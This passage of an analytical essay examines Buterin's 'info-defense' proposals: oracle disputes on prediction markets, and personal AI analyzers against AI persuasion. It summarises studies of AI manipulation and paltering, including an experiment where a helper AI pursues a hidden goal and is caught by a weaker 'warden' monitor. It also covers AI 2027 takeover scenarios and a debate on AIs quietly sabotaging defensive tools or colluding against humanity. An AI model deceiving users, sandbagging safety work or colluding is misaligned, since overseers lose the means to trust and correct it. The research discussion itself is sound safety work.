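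Insider trading can make prices more accurate. An official who knows a decision in advance and bets on it moves the price toward the right answer, which helps a reader who only wants that answer. But other traders may leave if they expect to lose to insiders, and the bets can reveal information that should stay secret. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reported that such bets were exposing military plans. An enemy who sees the price on an attack jump overnight is warned too. Election markets also have problems. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, Utah Public Radio's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reported that the company had looked into dozens of cases.

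### Who decides what happened

Every market needs someone to declare the result, and this is the biggest difficulty for the idea that markets can do without an arbiter. Kalshi decides internally, so the company is the arbiter. Polymarket relies on UMA, an oracle, meaning a system that supplies a blockchain with facts about the outside world. NexusFi describes the steps:

1. Someone proposes a result, and others have two hours to challenge it. If nobody does, the market pays out.
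2. After a first challenge the process starts again, with a new proposal and another two hours.
3. After a second challenge, people who hold UMA's token vote on the result, and each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it.

Crowdfund Insider's *Polymarket and UMA are Building Prediction Markets Oracle with EigenLayer* traces the vote to Buterin's SchellingCoin proposal, which rewards voters for matching the majority. In theory, strangers who can't coordinate will all pick the truth, because it is the easiest answer for each to expect from the others. Users dispute only about 1% of proposed results, according to the article.

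The theory works less well when a few voters dominate and have bets of their own. A Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, summarised by The Defiant (2026), found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. At least 60% of active voters were linked to Polymarket accounts, and in about one in five disputes at least one voter had a bet on the result. Disputes are also becoming more common, with more than 1,150 in the first part of 2026, already above the 2025 total.

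One of the largest arose in a market that would pay Yes if the American and Iranian governments reached a "permanent peace deal" no later than June 15, 2026. Under the contract, an agreement counted only if it stated that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise clearly signaled a "lasting end to hostilities". Just before the deadline, the two governments announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Some traders thought this was enough, but others replied that an interim agreement is by definition not permanent.

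Everyone could read the same announcement, so more evidence about it would not have settled the argument. In *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, Chepkova (2026) observed that financial markets had largely moved on while Polymarket's traders were still debating whether the event had happened. UMA's token holders voted on the question, and in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, Dina (2026) reported that nine of them controlled half the voting power. Two days after the deadline, with voting still open, more than 99% of the voting power used had gone to Yes, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*. This result is weak evidence that Yes was the right reading, because voters earn rewards for joining the majority and the votes of a few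 large holders can signal which side will win.

An attacker can also buy votes. *ETH-Staked Oracle for Prediction Markets*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, points out that more than $7 million in bets has depended on a token with a total value of about $50 million. An attacker needs only enough tokens to outvote the people who take part, which can cost far less than buying the whole supply. The proposal would tie votes to Ethereum's own currency, which has a much larger total value. That would make an attack more expensive, but it would not resolve disagreements over what "permanent" means.

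Contract writers can reduce disputes by naming a source in advance. One current Polymarket contract concerns bitcoin held by Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified creator, and it counts activity only in wallets that the analytics company Arkham attributes to Nakamoto. This makes Arkham the authority on who owns the wallets, but users still disputed the outcome. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported that by December 2026 users had challenged two proposed Yes results.

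According to Hong, Buterin wrote in May 2026 that a reliable oracle matters more to a prediction market than the way people trade. Few contracts are disputed, so most never need a ruling. But the contested questions that info-defense is meant for are the most likely to reach a vote. For these questions, Polymarket relies on a small group of mostly anonymous voters instead of a central arbiter, and some of those voters have bet on the outcome.

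### Betting on an event and then causing it

A person who can profit from a disaster has a reason to cause one. In 2024 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, raised this concern about contracts on terrorism, assassination and war.

Buterin replies that the stock market already gives people an incentive to cause disasters for profit. A politician with a "CAUSE DISASTER" button could bet against the whole stock market and then press it. In a post quoted by MEXC, he adds that "small-scale markets over large-scale events are not like this", because a few thousand dollars is too little to make anyone start a war. He opposes markets on assassinations.

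His reply is convincing for wars and crashes but not for small events that one person controls. A National Football League executive complained to lawmakers about contracts on whether broadcasters would say phrases such as "concussion protocol" during a game. A commentator could settle that bet by saying the phrase, and trading shares offers no similar temptation. Bets on news have the same weakness if a contract depends on one official's statement or one reporter's article, because a bettor could then profit by getting that person to say something false.

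### Buterin's second thoughts

By February 2026 Buterin was "starting to worry" about prediction markets. He wrote that they were focusing on short-term cryptocurrency prices and sports betting, which offer excitement but no "societal information value". DL News had reported in December that sport made up more than 90% of Kalshi's volume.

Buterin attributed the drift to how the markets pay for information. Informed traders profit only if someone else loses, and most of the losers are amateur gamblers. He saw nothing immoral in taking money from people with "dumb opinions", but he called it "cursed" to rely on them too much, because a platform that needs uninformed bets will encourage its users to make them.

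Buterin would rather the losing side be people buying protection. A family worried about rising rents could hold contracts that pay out if rents go up, and accept a small expected loss as people do with insurance. An AI on the user's own device would study the household's spending and choose the contracts. Informed traders would then have trading partners who are neither foolish nor deceived. This would also move the markets away from info-defense, since families need protection against rising food and housing prices, but few need it against a false rumour about an election.

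### Claims that no market can settle

A market can only check a claim that some later observation will confirm or refute. Claims about the past often can't be settled this way. Traders can bet on whether a court or an agency will endorse such a claim, but the price then reflects the expected verdict and may be poor evidence of the truth. In early 2020, a contract on whether the World Health Organization would describe Covid as airborne by the end of that year would have resolved to No. A reader who took the low price as evidence against airborne spread would have been wrong, as the organization was.

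Some claims about the past can be tested later. Buterin suggests markets on whether a scientific finding will hold up when another laboratory repeats the experiment, and he says that early trials seem to have worked. Such markets suit science because repeating the experiment produces new evidence. A rumour that officials rigged last week's vote count has no experiment to repeat, and it may do its damage long before a market on the outcome of an investigation pays out.

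Prediction markets cannot test claims about values, because no event will show whether a tax is fair or a war is just. Much political misinformation also uses accurate figures to give a false impression, and a contract on whether a statement is "misleading" would need a judge to decide. Community Notes and professional fact-checkers can at least supply the missing context.

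## Personal AI against persuasion by a more capable AI

Community Notes and prediction markets deal with claims that many people see at once. A chatbot can work on one person at a time in a private conversation, where there is no public post for others to correct. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin lists persuasion among three ways an AI might take over the world, and matches each with a defence:

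- Hacking, which cyber-defense would resist.
- An engineered plague, which bio-defense would contain.
- Persuading people to trust the AI or to turn against one another, which info-defense would counter.

Persuasion can weaken other defences because people must want to use them. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin estimates that existing ideas could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20. His rough figures are 4 for cleaner air, 3 for tests that immediately detect infection, so people stay home, and 1.5 for stronger immunity, which multiply to 18. If an AI persuaded everyone to ignore the tests, the factor would drop to 6. Measles, which one patient typically passes to 12 or more people without immunity, would keep spreading. In Buterin's worst case, the AI convinces enough people that they need no defences and that anyone who builds them is a criminal.

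This supposed ability to change beliefs far more effectively than any human could is known as super-persuasion.

### An analyzer on the user's side

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, imagines a company called OpenBrain building superhuman AI by 2027. In its worse ending, the company wrongly believes that its AI is safe, and in mid-2030 the AI that by then controls the world kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

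Buterin expects slower progress but accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. He objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from that pace. If the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can put air filters in our buildings. He applies the same reasoning to persuasion and proposes two remedies.

One defense is a less uniform information system, in which no single platform reaches everyone. Buterin thinks the internet is already fragmenting in this way, and he welcomes the change. Fragmentation would make it harder to flood the whole public with one message, but it does little against an AI that can talk to each person separately. It could also weaken Community Notes, which needs people who disagree to rate notes in the same place.

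The other is AI that runs on the user's device and acts in the user's interest. It would check what the user sees online for threats and manipulative design. A superintelligent persuader would then face "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer", as Buterin puts it. Running the analyzer locally keeps the user's messages private and avoids creating a new central arbiter.

Buterin's example of an early personal defence tool is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone and can check links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. He considers scam protection, which wallets such as MetaMask already offer, a natural market for testing more ambitious tools. Both examples fall far short of what he wants. A wallet's list of scam sites protects against a site only after someone has reported it, and an AI could argue for its own release without sending a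 suspicious link.

He concedes that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult on a short timeline. As a fallback, he would equip important decision-makers, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers at some companies. He reasons that their judgement counts most if everything important happens within one election cycle. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs. Equipping this group is a much smaller job, but it leaves the public unprotected, and officials respond to public pressure between elections too.

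### How far AI can move people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with an AI that argued for one side, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, the conversation moved them on average 9.4 points towards the AI's side. The researchers estimated that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

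Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training predicted a gain of 1.59 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Using information about the participant added less than half a point. The number of checkable claims the AI made best predicted how persuasive it was, but accuracy fell as persuasion improved. In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

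AI also beats skilled humans at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen and prepared for the issues. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. But when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. This is encouraging for Buterin because the AI's advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly, and an analyzer can read and answer just as quickly.

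Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Supplying facts helped change attitudes but gave no advantage in getting signatures, and most of the effect on behaviour was among people who already sympathised. An analyzer that only checked facts would miss much of this influence.

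These effects are large for a conversation of about ten minutes, but they fall well short of super-persuasion. The participants were also paid, and few voters would choose to have a long political argument with a chatbot. But the experiments tested short conversations, and newer models are more capable than the ones they used. An AI seeking power could talk to someone for months, and it would not have to convince everybody.

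### Misleading people with true statements

Buterin's hope would be easier to defend if true arguments were naturally more persuasive than false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with an AI that argued either for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief, on a 100-point scale, for three versions of GPT-4o.

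| Version | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. Participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. People therefore can't rely on their own impression of an AI to tell whether it is misleading them.

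The instruction helped a lot, partly because the model sometimes refused to argue for the theory. When it did argue, it made far fewer false claims but still had 64% of the standard version's effect. It did this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which is called paltering.

Paltering, or misleading people with a selection of true facts, is a serious problem for the other info-defense tools. A community note can add context to a public post, but nobody writes notes on private chats. A prediction market prices future events, and paltering may not involve any prediction. An analyzer that reads the whole conversation could at least detect what the other AI has left out.

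The personal AI would need a good idea of what manipulation is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine. In the paper's experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, the number of manipulative cues an AI used did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. An analyzer that only counted such cues could flag harmless conversations and miss effective manipulation.

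After the misleading conversations with the version without safeguards, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, and its source did not have to work out which claims were false, as a real analyzer would.

### Testing the protection

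A simple warning can make a chatbot less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which some participants were told that developers or users can prompt a chatbot to persuade and that it may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in political attitudes by 48% without significantly reducing general trust in AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which reports a British experiment with 1,500 people, also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive.

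Warnings would do harm if they also made people ignore good evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI that argues against conspiracy theories, suggests they may not have this effect. The AI's influence depended mainly on evidence, and telling participants that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken that influence. Perhaps warnings make people resist one-sided arguments while leaving them open to strong facts, but this is still a guess because the two sets of experiments used different topics and warnings.

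A smaller study, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), tested a browser tool in which an animated dog alerts the user to manipulative messages as they appear. Among 150 participants, these live alerts cut compliance with the AI's slanted recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Briefing people beforehand had no significant effect, and neither did making them write a response to each alert, but with about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Most participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves.

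The closest test of Buterin's proposal is *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), which gave 120 people tasks such as choosing an investment or deciding which files a coding assistant could open. In some tasks, the AI helper had a hidden goal, such as steering the user to a fund with high fees. A second, weaker AI, the "warden", read the conversation and privately advised some of the users. The helper achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one.

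The researchers also ran simulations in which AI models played the users. Manipulation succeeded in 34.7% of cases without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. This supports Buterin's claim that the analyzer can be somewhat less capable than the persuader, but it doesn't show that the analyzer can be far less capable or that it would still work against an AI trained to evade it.

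The warden also made users suspicious of honest helpers, and good decisions in those conversations fell by 8.6 percentage points. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the warden would do more good than harm only if more than about one conversation in five was manipulative (35.0 × 0.2 is roughly 8.6 × 0.8). Manipulation is probably rarer than that in most people's conversations. An analyzer for everyday use would need far fewer false alarms, but one for a minister or a power-station engineer could already be worthwhile, because a single successful manipulation could be disastrous. This is a good reason to take Buterin's fallback seriously.

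### Could anyone build a loyal analyzer?

These experiments used present-day models that did what the researchers told them. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objected that in his scenario's worse ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so leaders would have no trustworthy analyzer nearly as capable as the persuader. OpenBrain's main rival, a Chinese company, would have taken the same shortcuts, and American leaders wouldn't trust its product anyway.

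One possible reply is to use an AI too weak to plan a takeover but good enough to spot manipulation. The warden simulations give this idea some support, but the gap between a trusted older model and a superintelligence could be much larger than any gap in those simulations. Kokotajlo's objection therefore remains the hardest to answer.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one alliance, and those same AIs would develop the defensive technology. They could fail to produce a tool that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version. Having more AI companies might not help, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data.

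Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeover, partly defended Buterin. He argued that staff who wanted to survive could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, staff would have evidence that it was holding back and could train it not to. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the ones that mattered, and that staff would never agree on whether this was sinister. Davidson admitted that a company probably wouldn't make the effort. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences.

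They also disagreed about how far behind a defender can safely be. Kokotajlo thought six months would probably be too far. Davidson thought a six-month lag could be fine, since an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. If Davidson is right, one trustworthy AI company could protect people even if its competitors' systems were dangerous, which is a reason not to merge all the companies into one project. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, warned that several untrustworthy AIs might cooperate against humanity. Davidson answered that any one of them could instead make a deal with people and expose the others.

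Buterin's case therefore depends on power staying divided. He acknowledges that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of caution about AI, had not yet read Buterin's essay when he made the more general objection that society rarely builds defences before it needs them. If defensive AI were going to stay ahead, he asked, where was the AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots? Researchers have since shown that AI can correct false beliefs and warn of manipulation, so the technical prospects look better than his question implied. But his point about deployment still stands, because the warden and the watchdog are research prototypes, while chatbots that can persuade already have a vast audience.

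### Buying time

Critics of Buterin's 2023 essay had already raised a version of this problem. The criticism he found most compelling was that defences take too long. The critics argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up good technology isn't enough, and governments must also slow down the dangerous kind. Buterin responded with two policies in *d/acc: one year later*.

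The milder proposal is legal liability for harm. Buterin would hold users mainly liable, because they decide what the AI does. He would also extend liability to the companies that supply or develop it, since users may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. Liability suits hacking better than persuasion, because a court can trace a break-in more easily than a change of mind. It also does little to restrain armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

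If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own chips.

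This gives three institutions great power over AI, which fits poorly with Buterin's dislike of central control, although they would not rule on what is true. The design also helps against a persuasive AI. Any one institution could stop the chips by refusing to sign, so the AI would have to keep all three convinced every week. Their officials would be obvious candidates to receive the first good analyzers.

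Buterin calls both policies temporary, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what needs a supercomputer today. The policies give defences more time to develop, but there may be less time than he expected. In July 2025 he wrote that the length of tasks AI could complete alone was doubling about every seven months. He calculated that, at that rate, by the mid-2030s AI would be able to complete tasks as long as a human career. He added that his arguments become "more compelling the longer the timelines are".

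In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the tasks AI models could complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take people up to 27 hours. Reaching a career of 80,000 working hours would take about 11.5 more doublings, or three and a half years at the new pace. That moves Buterin's date to the first half of 2030, close to the date of the catastrophe in *AI 2027*.

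Faster progress also makes the same delay a bigger disadvantage for the defender. An analyzer six months behind the persuader can handle tasks a little over half as long if the doubling time is seven months, but only about a third as long if it is 3.6 months.

Software tasks are a poor measure of persuasion, which improved only slowly with model size in the 2025 experiments. An analyzer is also software, so people could install it much faster than they could fit air filters in every building. But learning to make an AI loyal and getting people to use it are slow, and shorter timelines leave less time for both. Buterin's hope of giving everyone an analyzer is now much harder to rely on. The case for equipping decision-makers first and preparing a hardware pause is stronger than when he wrote.
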